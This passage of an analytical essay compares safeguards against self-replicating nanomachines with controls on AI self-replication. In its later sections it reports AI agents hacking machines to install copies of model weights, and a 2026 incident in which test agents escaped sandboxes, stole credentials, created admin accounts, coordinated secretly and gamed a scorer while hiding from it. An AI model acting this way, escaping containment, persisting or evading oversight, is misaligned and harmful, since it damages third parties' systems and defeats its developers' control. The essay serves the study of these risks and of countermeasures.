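4. The factory reports its status continuously, so the controller can detect tampering and shut down a model that has a security flaw.
5. If the connection is cut, the factory disables itself permanently.

An approved factory could also build unlimited copies of itself, because each copy would have the same restrictions. Designers would work with blocks of a billion atoms, a thousand on each side. The blocks would be small enough to make almost any product but too large to do the molecular work of a new, unrestricted factory, provided that no block contained machinery for that work.

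This is the broadcast architecture with a permission system added. It fixes the weakness that a thief could replay a recorded signal, because the factory is large enough to contain a computer that checks signatures. But a single successful break would defeat it. Phoenix and Treder acknowledged that anyone who got a factory to build unapproved products could make an unrestricted factory and distribute copies. They thought engineers could make the controls "virtually unbreakable" and mentioned digital rights management, the software locks on music and films, as a coming use of the same techniques. But hackers had already broken the locks on DVDs in 1999. Distributing the factories widely would make a break more likely, since every would-be attacker could get one to practise on.

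Permanent shutdown also has a drawback. Phoenix and Treder listed emergency aid among the main benefits of nanofactories, but disasters often cut communications, and every factory in the area would then permanently disable itself. A factory that only paused would be more useful, but it would also give a thief more time.

The controller would also give whoever ran it the power to decide what everyone else could make. Phoenix and Treder wrote that further regulation would be needed to protect "existing commercial and military institutions", which suggests that the interests of those institutions might come first. According to Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, policy must weigh private abuse of technology against government abuse, and the watchers "often aren't very well watched". *Molecular Manufacturing and 21st Century Policing* suggests that corporations could gain exclusive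 control of the technology, or that governments could use it for surveillance and repression in the name of protecting citizens. Freitas (2006), in *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory*, doubted that industry would fund personal nanofactories and then allow their unrestricted sale, so companies might want a controller for reasons unrelated to safety.

Phoenix and Treder treated competent administration as a condition of their plan, but they did not explain in that proposal who would supervise the administrators. By 2014 Phoenix was more worried about a secret government project. He told GiveWell that it would be safer for hobbyists and academics to develop the technology gradually and in public, which would give society time to adjust and reduce the chance of one country getting far ahead. GiveWell recorded this as a reversal of his position. His new view is also hard to reconcile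 with the restricted factory, which requires somebody to build the controls into the first nanofactory and keep every rival design from spreading.

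## How the voluntary norm fared

The Guidelines could only restrain people who accepted them. Zyvex became their first corporate supporter in June 2000, in the same announcement that made them public. Its head, Von Ehr, said that two of his senior scientists, Merkle and Freitas, had helped to prepare them, so the first endorsement came from a company whose own staff had worked on the rules. Freitas and Merkle had good reason to list other supporters in the history they published in 2004, but they named no other company, and no funding agency or professional society, and any that signed up later did so quietly.

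Between 2000 and 2003 Jacobstein moderated several seminars at the Aspen Institute, a Washington policy forum, that used the Guidelines in a wider discussion of the risks of nanotechnology. But biotechnology companies, which already engineered living replicators, had their own code, the "Bioethics Statement of Principles", which Freitas and Merkle judged considerably less restrictive than the Guidelines. These companies had no reason to replace it with rules about machines they did not make.

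In version 6, Jacobstein conceded that discussing long-term risk and regulation "made acceptance difficult". In 2006 the typical nanotechnology company sold particles or coatings. Signing a code against self-replicating machines would not have restricted its laboratory work, but it would have suggested to customers and investors that such machines were a real prospect and that the company's business involved them. Smalley had already argued that such talk endangered public funding. Von Ehr proposed that funding agencies require a pledge, which would have overcome this reluctance because researchers who wanted the money would have had to sign. No agency seems to have adopted the proposal.

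### The study that Congress ordered

Foresight had more success in Washington. In April 2003 Christine Peterson, Foresight's president, and Ray Kurzweil, who sat on Zyvex's board, testified before the science committee of the House of Representatives. Both then advised on amendments to H.R. 766, a bill to fund nanotechnology research, and the House used the Guidelines to word one of the amendments. The bill passed the House by a large majority on 7 May 2003. It called on the National Academy of Sciences to study whether the safe development of nanotechnology needed standards, guidelines or strategies, and listed seven subjects for the study.

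President Bush signed the Senate's version in December. In the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), Congress kept most of the list.

| Subject in the House bill | In the enacted law |
|---|---|
| Self-replicating nanoscale machines or devices | Kept |
| Release of such machines in natural environments | Kept |
| Distribution of molecular manufacturing development | Dropped |
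| Encryption | Kept |
| Defensive technologies | Kept |
| Nanotechnology as "human brain extenders" | Reworded as the enhancement of human intelligence |
| Nanotechnology in developing artificial intelligence | Kept |

The first five subjects match rules or recommendations in the Guidelines. Congress also set an earlier deadline for the study. The House had allowed six years, but the law made the study part of a review due by 10 June 2005, eighteen months after the signing.

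Freitas and Merkle wrote that the final law had abandoned all this and called only for a study of "molecular self-assembly", the process by which molecules arrange themselves into larger structures. They were mistaken, as they quoted section 5(b) of the law and the study of self-replicating machines is in section 5(c), directly below it. The error matters somewhat because it gave the impression that Congress had refused to consider replicators, when it had ordered an official body to consider them.

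Drexler's supporters had better reason to be disappointed by section 5(b). They wanted a study of whether machines could build things by placing molecules, but the section called for a study of self-assembly, a different process that chemists already used every day. Reynolds compared this to studying whether integrated circuits are feasible. Congress had therefore asked whether the country needed rules for self-replicating machines without asking whether anyone could build one. *Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003), a commentary on the trade news site Nanotechnology Now, urged readers to ask their representatives for a study of molecular manufacturing.

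The law gave little help to anyone who hoped to enforce a norm through grants. It authorised about $3.7 billion over four years, including about $25 million, or 0.7 percent, for the Environmental Protection Agency. According to NIH's summary, *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, the final text also removed the funding levels for NIH, whose gene-splicing rules Foresight had used as a model.

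### What the National Research Council answered

A committee of the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academies, had the job of answering Congress. The council's *Statement of Task* repeats the six subjects of section 5(c), beginning with self-replicating machines. The committee published its review as *A Matter of Size* (National Research Council, 2006). The chapter on responsible development concentrates on research into environmental, health and safety effects, and its text does not mention self-replicating machines. The committee concluded that nobody could yet assess the risk of engineered nanomaterials rigorously, and it recommended more research on their effects.

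A workshop the committee held in March 2005 gives some idea of how this happened. Speakers came from the EPA, Intel, and the chemical and forest products industries, and most of them talked about toxicity, terminology and public trust. The session that covered defensive technologies included a talk by George Khushf, a philosopher at the University of South Carolina, on using nanotechnology to enhance human beings. In 2003, researchers at his university had won $1.3 million from the National Science Foundation for a programme that was to examine, among other things, the "problems of self-replication". By 2006, the committee was describing what appears to be the same programme as an exercise in engaging the public.

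The workshop's reading list includes Joy's essay, Crichton's novel *Prey*, Phoenix and Drexler's paper on fixed factories, and two works by Reynolds. It does not include the Guidelines, though Reynolds's 2003 article reprints their main principles at the end.

The public did not press the committee to say more. Dietram Scheufele, a communication researcher at the University of Wisconsin, told the workshop that the 706 people in his 2004 survey worried most about losing their privacy, and also about a new arms race and lost American jobs. They worried least about self-replicating robots. Jane Macoubrie, who had run a separate survey of 1,536 people and a set of discussion groups, reported that the groups based their concerns on past experience with industry and government and had little fear of runaway robots. These results are better evidence about the politics than about the danger, since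 52 percent of the people in Macoubrie's survey had heard nothing about nanotechnology.

On feasibility, the committee went further than Congress had asked. It decided to consider manufacturing systems that could build complex products with molecular precision, which is close to what Drexler had proposed. The National Research Council committee first explained why self-assembly alone would not get there. Self-assembly has no way of correcting errors, so the chance of a fatal mistake rises with the number of parts. If each part has a probability p of going into the wrong place, the share of perfect products with n parts is

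Y = (1 − p)ⁿ

If one placement in 10,000 goes wrong, about 37 percent of products with 10,000 parts would be perfect, but only about 1 in 22,000 of those with 100,000 parts. Living cells and factories avoid this problem by checking and sorting parts between stages.

The committee found Drexler's alternative hard to evaluate because many of its key concepts had not been demonstrated experimentally. It accepted that his arguments used established science, but placed them outside mainstream science and engineering, in a tradition of visionary analysis. It cited Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on reaching space by rocket as an example of that tradition. The comparison leaves room for Drexler to be right, since Sputnik reached orbit 54 years later. The committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict the error rates, speed or efficiency that Drexler's systems would eventually achieve,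 and it advised funders to support researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

The committee sided with neither Smalley nor Drexler. Its only date was a rough one based on chipmaking. If the smallest features factories can print kept halving every five years, manufacturers would reach atomic scale in about 40 years, or around 2046. In 2000, the researchers Jacobstein polled had expected molecular manufacturing within about fifteen years.

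Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* presented the review as good news and highlighted its suggestions for further research. That was a fair reading of the feasibility chapter, but the emphasis suggests that Foresight now cared more about feasibility than about the rules. The drafters had wanted rules to be ready before the technology was, but the review gave them a modest case for starting the experiments and no official support for the rules. The last version of the Guidelines, Version 6, came out the same year.

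### Where the rule-making went

The rules and standards that nanotechnology acquired after 2004 concerned particles. The American National Standards Institute set up a nanotechnology panel in 2004. ASTM International, which writes technical standards for industry, formed Committee E56, with more than 100 organisations and individuals from 12 countries. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) created a technical committee, TC 229, which planned its first meeting for November 2005 in Britain. These groups worked on definitions, measurement methods and safe handling. IEEE, the electrical engineers' institute, had already agreed on a standard way to measure the electrical properties of carbon nanotubes.

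Unlike replicators, nanoscale particles already existed, there was evidence that they could cause harm, and several agencies had laws that might apply to them. The EPA counted some 750 to 800 American companies working in the field. In 2004, two teams put carbon nanotubes into the windpipes of mice and rats, and each reported toxic effects unlike those of ordinary soot-like particles. The existing laws did not fit well. The EPA, for example, had to decide whether a familiar substance made into nanoscale particles counted as a new chemical.

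The standards were also useful to companies. Daniel Gamota of Motorola told the committee's workshop that manufacturers needed them to buy well-characterised nanoparticles from different suppliers, and that without them researchers could not repeat one another's experiments. But Vicki Colvin of Rice University warned that most companies outside electronics did not yet see how standards would help their profits, so academics would have to write many of them. Companies that hesitated over standards for products they already sold were unlikely to sign a code for machines that nobody could make.

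The federal nanotechnology programme planned to spend $38.5 million, or 3.7 percent of its budget, on environmental, health and safety research in 2006. The advocacy group Environmental Defense wanted at least $100 million a year, but neither figure included work on replicators.

### Replicators in the laboratory

Scientists have since built several systems that copy themselves in a limited sense, and others have been planning more ambitious ones. In 2004 and 2005, while one National Academies committee was leaving self-replicating machines out of its review, a focus group at another National Academies event had the task of planning a synthetic self-replicator. These projects offer a rough check on the norm, because the Guidelines would have been relevant if researchers had been heading toward autonomous replicators, whether or not anyone had signed them.

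The work closest to the drafters' concerns uses DNA origami, a method of folding a long strand of DNA into a chosen shape with many short strands. He, Sha and colleagues described it in *Exponential growth and selection in self-replicating materials from DNA origami rafts* (2017). The team starts with pairs of flat DNA rafts as templates and adds a large supply of single rafts. One round of copying works like this:

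1. The experimenters cool the mixture, and single rafts stick to the matching rafts in each template.
2. They shine ultraviolet light on the mixture, which bonds the neighbouring new rafts to each other.
3. They heat the mixture, and the new pair comes away from the old one.
4. Both pairs serve as templates in the next round.

After 24 rounds, the team had more than 7 million copies for each original, compared with about 16.8 million if the population had doubled perfectly. Each round multiplied the population by about 1.93 on average. The team also made two varieties of raft and showed that the acidity of the liquid determined which one took over. Version 3.7 of the Guidelines discouraged evolution in self-replicating manufacturing systems, and the team had deliberately produced natural selection. It was a very restricted kind, because the team designed both varieties and no new ones appeared.

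The rafts need the single rafts, the lamp and the cycle of heating and cooling to copy themselves. They therefore depend on both a vitamin part and an outside signal, although nobody designed this dependence as a safeguard. A raft has no machinery to make other rafts, and adding it would have been far harder than what the team did.

Xenobots are clusters of cells from frog embryos. Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021), in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, put such clusters into a dish with thousands of loose frog stem cells. The clusters swim by beating tiny hairs on their surface, pushing loose cells into piles as they go. Piles that are large enough grow into new swimming clusters, which can push together piles of their own. The process died out after at most two generations, but a computer search for better shapes found a C-shaped cluster that extended it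 to four.

Every cell in a xenobot contains a frog's entire genome, so a xenobot carries a lot of information. But it can't make new cells for its offspring from simple chemicals in the dish, and the experimenters had to provide fresh cells for each generation. It resembles the robot in NASA's 1980 study that replicates by putting fuses into other robots.

Living cells come much closer to the machine the guidelines forbid. *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome* (Hutchison et al., 2016) describes a bacterium from the J. Craig Venter Institute with a chemically made genome of only 473 genes. It can copy its genome and build its own parts, so it would be an autonomous replicator under the definition in version 6 if it were a device. It needs a rich broth because it lacks the genes for making many ordinary nutrients.

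| System | What it copies | What people had to supply | Autonomous under the version 6 definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA rafts (2017) | A pairing of two rafts | Finished single rafts, ultraviolet light, heating and cooling | No |
| Xenobots (2021) | A cluster of frog cells | Loose living cells for every generation | No |
| Minimal bacterium (2016) | The whole cell | Nutrient broth and suitable conditions | Yes, if it counts as a device |

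None of these systems could survive in the open for long, so all of them would comply with the central rule of version 3.7. This is weak evidence that the norm had any influence. The researchers were unable to make the first two systems less dependent, and the third was dependent because researchers had removed genes to find out which ones a cell can live without. Biologists also had their own safety rules, which predated the Guidelines. The Ottawa team's placing of single atoms, the work closest to Drexler's own proposal, involves no copying.

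### The call against mirror bacteria

Biologists have recently attempted something much closer to the Foresight drafters' project. The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves. Proteins in living things consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and DNA has right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would have the opposite of both. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, a December 2024 article in Science, Adamala and 37 other scientists warned against trying to make one. A technical report of about 300 pages accompanied the article.

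They argued that immune systems recognise many invaders by molecular shape and might fail to respond to a mirror bacterium. Viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would have the same difficulty. The organism could then cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants and spread through the environment. Such an organism would be a form of gray goo that does not require a new kind of chemistry or a machine that can digest everything.

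Most food has the wrong handedness for a mirror bacterium, which could limit its growth much as a dependence on artificial vitamins would limit a replicator. But the scientists argued that it might not starve, because some nutrients have no handedness, certain bacteria can already grow on them, and engineers could give a mirror bacterium the ability to use common sugars. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, even with engineered containment, unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The Foresight drafters had treated artificial fuels and vitamins as reasons to permit a replicator, but the scientists thought that people could make mistakes with such features or remove them on purpose.

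The two efforts differ in other ways that may explain their reception:

- The biologists drew the line at one organism. They wanted work on mirror-image proteins and other molecules, which may be useful as drugs, to continue.
- Some of the signatories had something to lose. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working toward a mirror cell and gave it up.
- They addressed funders directly, asking them to make clear that they would not pay for the work. Foresight's only comparable appeal was Von Ehr's remark in a press release.
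- The signatories included leading figures in immunology, ecology and synthetic biology, among them two Nobel laureates. No similar group of chemists ever stood behind the Foresight Guidelines.

The call drew wide attention, and scientists met to discuss it in Paris and Manchester during 2025. Some researchers objected that the danger was speculative and that broad restrictions could hold back useful work on mirror molecules, much as critics of Joy had argued about nanotechnology. The scientists who made the call thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so this norm, like the Guidelines, has not faced a serious attempt to break it. However, at least one person who was able to pursue the forbidden work has stopped, whereas the Guidelines were never tested in this way.

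### Three verdicts

In 2003 Reynolds, one of the drafters, gave the most favourable early judgment of the Guidelines. He called the regime for biotechnology the most successful example of technology control in the twentieth century, and credited professional culture more than law. He argued that scientists who share a norm can notice misconduct that no official would see, follow the norm where the law can't reach, and pass it on to their coworkers. He thought the Guidelines could begin the same process for nanotechnology.

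Reynolds also thought the guidelines would make a future panic over nanotechnology less damaging, because people would already have thought carefully about the technology. Congress, he wrote, tends to discover a new technology through sensational press coverage and then legislate in haste. His example was a 1995 magazine cover story on internet pornography, which drew on a study that critics later discredited and helped bring about the Communications Decency Act. The events of 2003 partly support him, since the House did consult Foresight and borrow its language. But Congress was voting to spend billions of dollars on nanotechnology that year and was not in a panic about it.

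Reynolds judged biotechnology's rules a success because the feared disasters had not happened and the industry had grown. The Guidelines can't be judged by that standard, because there has been neither a disaster nor an industry.

Dyson's view that the Guidelines were "a bit too cautious" has the same problem. A rule is too cautious if it prevents useful work that would have been safe, and nobody has identified any work that the Guidelines prevented. Freitas and Merkle's comparison with the biotechnology industry's principles supports Dyson's description of the text, but it doesn't show that the Guidelines prevented useful work.

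Lewis's observation that no research was waiting for such rules supports a second verdict, that the Guidelines were irrelevant. Reynolds had cited a warning, in a 2003 study by Imperial College London researchers for Greenpeace, that governments might impose a moratorium on nanotechnology if the industry did not regulate itself as the Guidelines proposed. The industry did not adopt the Guidelines, and no general moratorium followed. Regulators and companies dealt with particles through ordinary chemical safety procedures, and almost none of them seem to have felt a need for Foresight's rules.

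This verdict is persuasive about the years up to now, but it goes too far if it means that such rules could never matter. Rules written before a technology exists are irrelevant until it does, and the drafters chose to start early anyway.

The third verdict is that the norm has had no test, because the technology never arrived. For the central rule this is plainly right. Let N stand for the fact that nobody has built a free-ranging replicator. If the norm is effective, the probability of N is close to 1. If the norm is worthless, the probability of N is also close to 1, because nobody has known how to build one. The ratio

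P(N | norm effective) / P(N | norm worthless)

is therefore about 1, and an observation with a ratio of 1 should not change anyone's opinion. People who cite 26 years without gray goo as a success for voluntary restraint, and people who cite them as proof that restraint was unnecessary, are making the same mistake.

The parts of the Guidelines that did not depend on replicators were tested. On the available record, the only company to endorse the Guidelines after June 2000 employed two of the participants, no funder demanded the pledge, no professional society adopted the scorecards, and the National Research Council did not answer the question that Congress put to it. The Guidelines failed to win supporters outside their own circle even when complying required almost no sacrifice, so it is hard to believe that they would have held once a replicator was feasible and somebody had a reason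 to build it.

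## What an AI system needs in order to copy itself

Nobody has built a molecular machine that copies itself in the open, but *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), from Palisade Research, describes AI models breaking into a computer on a test network, installing their own weights and starting a working copy. Whether an AI system could do this on the open internet, and keep doing it, depends on what it needs and how much of that it can get without anyone's consent.

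According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), an agent that replicates itself has to copy its weights, application code and runtime environment onto other machines. The runtime environment includes the program that loads the weights onto processors. The agent must also get access to those machines, which takes money or someone's login credentials. It then has to keep that access when a bill is due or an administrator notices unusual activity.

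| What an AI system needs | What it is for | Nearest need of a molecular replicator |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | They determine what the model does | Plans |
| Computers with enough memory | They run the weights | Materials, and machinery to process them |
| Money or credentials | They give access to computers and power | Energy |
| Software to run the model and restart the agent | It turns a stored file into a working agent | The mechanism that reads the plans |
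| A way to persist | It keeps the copy running after people object | The ability to survive outdoors |

The comparison with molecular replicators works least well for computers. A molecular replicator would make its own machinery, while an AI system copies itself onto computers that people have already built. So no AI system is an autonomous replicator under version 6 of the Guidelines, which requires the ability to fabricate parts. An AI system is closer to a virus, which uses its host's machinery, than to a bacterium. Because it doesn't need to fabricate anything, it can copy itself in minutes or hours. But existing computers limit how many copies it can make, and people can switch them off.

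### Access to the weights

Claude and GPT models run on computers that their developers control, and other software exchanges text with them through an application programming interface (API). An agent built on one of these models can run commands on a laptop, but it cannot copy its own weights because they are stored in a distant data centre, in files it cannot open. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* gives this as the reason Palisade could not test whether such models copy their own weights.

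Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so an agent running on one may have them on its own machine, and it can download them again. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, describe how an "AI worm", a program that uses a model to spread between computers, could either carry the model's weights with it or download them from a public site each time. Both authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude and keeps its weights private.

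An agent that runs through an API is like the diamond box in the nanotechnology designs, which stops when the pressure pulses stop, because the agent stops working if the provider cuts off access. An open-weight agent is more like a replicator that can find the vitamin it needs in nature, since its weights are available to download.

Weights also differ from a bacterium's DNA in that a computer can copy them exactly and check the result. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) therefore had to add mutation on purpose. Its model, which has only 10,761 weights, writes a short program that loads the parent's weights, changes them slightly and saves them as the offspring. The offspring then writes its own program, and leaves no offspring if that program does not run or describes a network that the weights do not fit. A model with a trillion weights is about 93 million times larger, and a random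 change to it would probably do nothing useful. A large model could change itself in better ways, such as training a copy on new data, but these need far more computing power than copying does.

### What one copy costs

Some open-weight models, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, have about a trillion parameters, another word for weights. If each takes 8 bits, or one byte, the file is 10^12 bytes, or one terabyte. To run at a useful speed, the weights have to fit in the memory of accelerators, the specialised processors that AI models run on. Nvidia's H200 accelerator has 141 gigabytes, so the copy needs

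1,000 GB ÷ 141 GB ≈ 7.1

which means eight accelerators, the number in a standard server. They leave about 128 gigabytes free for the text that the model is working on.

Rents vary by provider and change from month to month. At an assumed $3 per accelerator per hour, the copy costs $24 an hour, $576 a day or about $210,000 a year. Rents of $2 to $5 would put the hourly cost between $16 and $40. Storing each weight in 4 bits halves the memory, so four accelerators would be enough instead of eight, usually with some loss of quality. A model with 122 billion parameters, the size Palisade used in some of its tests, would just fit on one accelerator at 8 bits, for $3 an hour.

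One running copy of a model can serve many agents, because the processors can work on many conversations at once. A thousand agents may therefore share a few copies of the weights, so the number of agents is a poor guide to how many times the model has been copied.

Moving the file also takes time. A terabyte takes about two and a quarter hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection and about 22 hours at a tenth of that speed.

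An AI system that pays for its own servers can copy itself only as fast as its copies earn money. Suppose a provider charges $24 an hour for a server and wants a $4,000 deposit before switching it on. A copy that earns $30 an hour has $6 left after rent and needs about 28 days to save the deposit for a second copy. If it earns $48 an hour, it needs about a week. If it earns less than $24, it eventually shuts down. This assumes that new copies find work as easily as the first one did, but finding work would become harder as the number of copies grew. A system running on stolen computers pays no rent, but the owners may notice that their expensive machines are being used for something else.

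### Tests of copying, from 2024 to 2026

In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University claimed that two open-weight models of about 70 billion parameters had crossed a "red line" by copying themselves. One model produced a separate running copy in 50 percent of trials and the other in 90 percent. The researchers told the models to copy themselves and gave them a machine that already held the weights and could run a second copy. The models only had to copy files, start a program and fix whatever went wrong, which is routine work for a system administrator. In its paper, Palisade makes a related criticism of earlier demonstrations, in which the agent already had access to the target computer. The 2024 result was real, but it covered only the software in the table, not the computers, money or persistence.

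The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covered more of the list in RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations published in 2025. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. Eleven of the evaluations cover obtaining weights, obtaining computers, copying the model onto them and keeping it there. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on these 11, while two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time by summer 2025.

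The 60 percent is a success rate on separate tasks, and a system that copies itself has to complete them in sequence. If each of the four stages succeeded 60 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would succeed

0.6^4 ≈ 0.13

or 13 percent of the time. Ten attempts would give about a 75 percent chance of at least one success, provided that a failed attempt did not alert anyone. The real chain is uneven. AISI found that the best models were strongest at getting money and computers, and weaker at copying themselves onto those computers and keeping access. It also simplified the tasks, and judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It had seen no model try to copy itself without being prompted.

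A system might still start copying itself as a by-product of ordinary work. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes two tests of this. In one, the agent must keep a group of running models responsive as demand changes, which gives it a reason to start more copies. The other tests whether the agent replicates when an automatic process keeps shutting down some of the services to free up resources. The paper's main concern is agents that ignore quotas or instructions not to multiply. These tests are relevant to AISI's finding because a model that never copies itself for its own sake might still do so to carry out a maintenance instruction.

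Palisade's experiments of May 2026 added the step of breaking into another computer. An open-weight Qwen model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, exploited a flaw in a target computer, transferred its full weights there and started a replica. The replica then did the same to another computer, in a chain of three hops. The researchers instructed the models to replicate and worked in an isolated environment, so the experiments measured the models' ability to replicate but not whether they would choose to.

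They also tested two closed models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Since neither can access its own weights, each had to install a Qwen model instead. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of attempts, and GPT-5.4 did substantially worse. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, had managed about 5 percent. But an Opus agent that installs Qwen has not copied itself. Qwen would have to carry out the next break-in, so the 81 percent success rate can't be assumed for later hops.

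The distinction may not matter for long. AISI put open-weight models four to eight months behind closed ones in general ability, so skills that a closed model shows without access to its weights should soon appear in models that anyone can download. On 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman published results that fit this pattern. They ran simplified tests of whether a model could spread across cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes, which are often poorly secured. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and stronger models completed the whole process. Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps individually but made mistakes when combining them. One model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

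This last result matters because large models are poorly suited to running on a TV box. At 8 bits each, 9 billion weights take up 9 gigabytes, less than a hundredth of the terabyte in the example above. Zhou and Freeman projected that small models would match GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate, and that small replicators might be possible soon afterwards. The projection's target is success in simplified tests, and real devices would be harder. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* (2026), a Reuters report on the study, notes that Anthropic had removed some of the security steps.

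Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to be slow, with a doubling time of days. If it doubled every three days, one infected device would become a million in about two months. Drexler's replicator, doubling every 1,000 seconds, would reach a million copies in under six hours. People would have much more time to respond to the AI system. But they would have to clean or disconnect every device, because there would be no central computer to switch off.

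### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone asking them to. OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could exploit software flaws, and had turned off some of the safeguards that its public products have. Agents got out of their sandboxes, the isolated virtual computers in which they were supposed to work, and reached the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories.

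OpenAI itself started the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack, though their number makes the episode look like replication. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with help from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for the test, and the group on the board grew as further batches started on 10 and 11 July and found it. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, wrote that before she joined the investigation she had thought one agent might have spawned several others. She instead found 1,200 separate agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another.

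AI agents sometimes start other agents. OpenAI gives some of its models a tool for launching a few subagents and dividing a task among them. Each subagent runs from OpenAI's weights on OpenAI's computers, where OpenAI can stop it. An agent that launched a thousand subagents this way would run up a large bill but would be no more independent than before. Full AI self-replication requires a working copy on computers that the developer doesn't control.

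OpenAI's account of the attack describes no agent copying its own weights, and METR's main findings do not mention it. OpenAI does not explicitly rule it out, and agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters on 19 July, so outsiders have to rely on its investigation. One file the agents copied during the attack was 731 megabytes. A trillion-parameter model at 8 bits is nearly 1,400 times as large, though OpenAI has not published the size of the research model.

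The agents could go so far without their weights partly because a model runs separately from the sandbox that carries out the actions it chooses. Agents that escaped from their sandboxes could send commands to the outside world while the weights stayed on OpenAI's processors. The programs they left on Hugging Face's servers received commands from them, much as Merkle's "gutless wonders" would receive commands from a central computer. Once OpenAI stopped running the research model on 25 July, that model could no longer send commands.

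The agents did obtain several of the other things in the table. They had computers, though OpenAI doesn't say that any of the machines they broke into ran a model. They had many credentials, including 14 sets of Hugging Face login tokens that they found exposed in public and shared with one another. They also achieved a kind of persistence, because notes and tools on the message board outlasted the agents that wrote them. On 19 July, agents based on another internal model used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's systems. Responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

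Stopping the agents was slow even though a single company controlled the weights. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, a week after it ended. On 23 July it reported that it had shut down every job that used the family of research models, but on 29 July it found one more version still running. It moved the weights to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), promised to control access to weights more tightly in general. This response suggests that OpenAI considered the weights worth protecting from its own agents, but it is not evidence that any agent had taken them.

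The agents also did not seem to be trying to survive or multiply. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and they tried to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and a few ended their runs early as a result, which is hard to explain if they had a strong drive for self-preservation. The attack is therefore good evidence that AI agents can gain access to other people's computers and credentials, but almost no evidence about whether they would use them to copy themselves.

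Cotra is more worried about something that would not require copying. She expects that within about six months of the attack, leading agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. The agents would run on the company's own weights, computers and electricity, and could recruit newer models as the company trained them. This is her personal forecast, and it depends on the company failing to notice. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But it built that monitoring with the July attack in mind, and Cotra worries that the next group of agents will hide from people as carefully as this one tried to hide from a scorer.

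## Designing AI systems that cannot run without outside inputs

Nanotechnologists could make a replicator depend on people by leaving out something it needs to run. A trained AI model's weights file is complete once training ends, so developers and regulators have to create that dependence with controls outside the model. They can keep the file private, encrypt it, control the chips that could run it, or limit how fast it can be copied out of the data centre.

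The table pairs the nanotechnology safeguards with their closest AI counterparts. It omits the encrypted blueprint, a safeguard against copying errors, because computers copy weights exactly.

| Nanotechnology safeguard | AI counterpart | Who withholds what | What happens then | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast instructions | Hosted model | The provider keeps the weights and can stop sending outputs | The customer's agent stops, and the customer has no copy | In everyday use |
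| Vitamin part | Encrypted weights that only approved chips can unlock | The developer withholds the decryption key | No new copy can start elsewhere, but running copies continue | Components on sale, full scheme at the prototype stage |
| Termination date | Chips that need a renewed licence | A regulator or manufacturer withholds the next licence | Everything on the chip stops or slows | Proposal |
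| Termination date | Expiring logins and spending limits | A cloud provider or account holder withholds access or money | The system gains no new computers, and paid ones shut down | In everyday use |
| Split control | A model or key divided between parties | Each party withholds its share | The model cannot run, or cannot start | Two-person approval in use, split models a proposal |
| None | Limits on outgoing data | The developer restricts traffic leaving its network | Copying to the outside slows, and operation continues | In use at Anthropic since 2025 |

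### Models that stay with the provider

An agent that uses a hosted model, such as Claude or GPT, gets each action from the provider, which can stop the agent at any step by not answering. This is a stronger version of the broadcast architecture than the diamond boxes used. A thief could have replayed a recording of their broadcast, but an agent's next instruction depends on the result of the last one, so a recording of old answers would be little use for a new task.

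The likeness to Merkle's design does not extend to the provider itself. Merkle put the plan in a central computer and the arms in separate constructors, so neither could build anything alone. A provider's data centre has the weights, accelerators, electricity and software needed to run the model. It is therefore more like a whole cell, which contains both the nucleus and the ribosomes, than like Merkle's central computer. Large providers also run the same weights in many places at once, so there are many complete copies to guard.

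Hosting therefore stops customers and their agents from copying the model, but not employees, intruders or agents that get into the provider's own systems. After its agents gained administrator access to a research cluster in July 2026, OpenAI had to move weights into restricted storage. Cotra fears a hidden operation that would run inside an AI company and never need to take the weights out.

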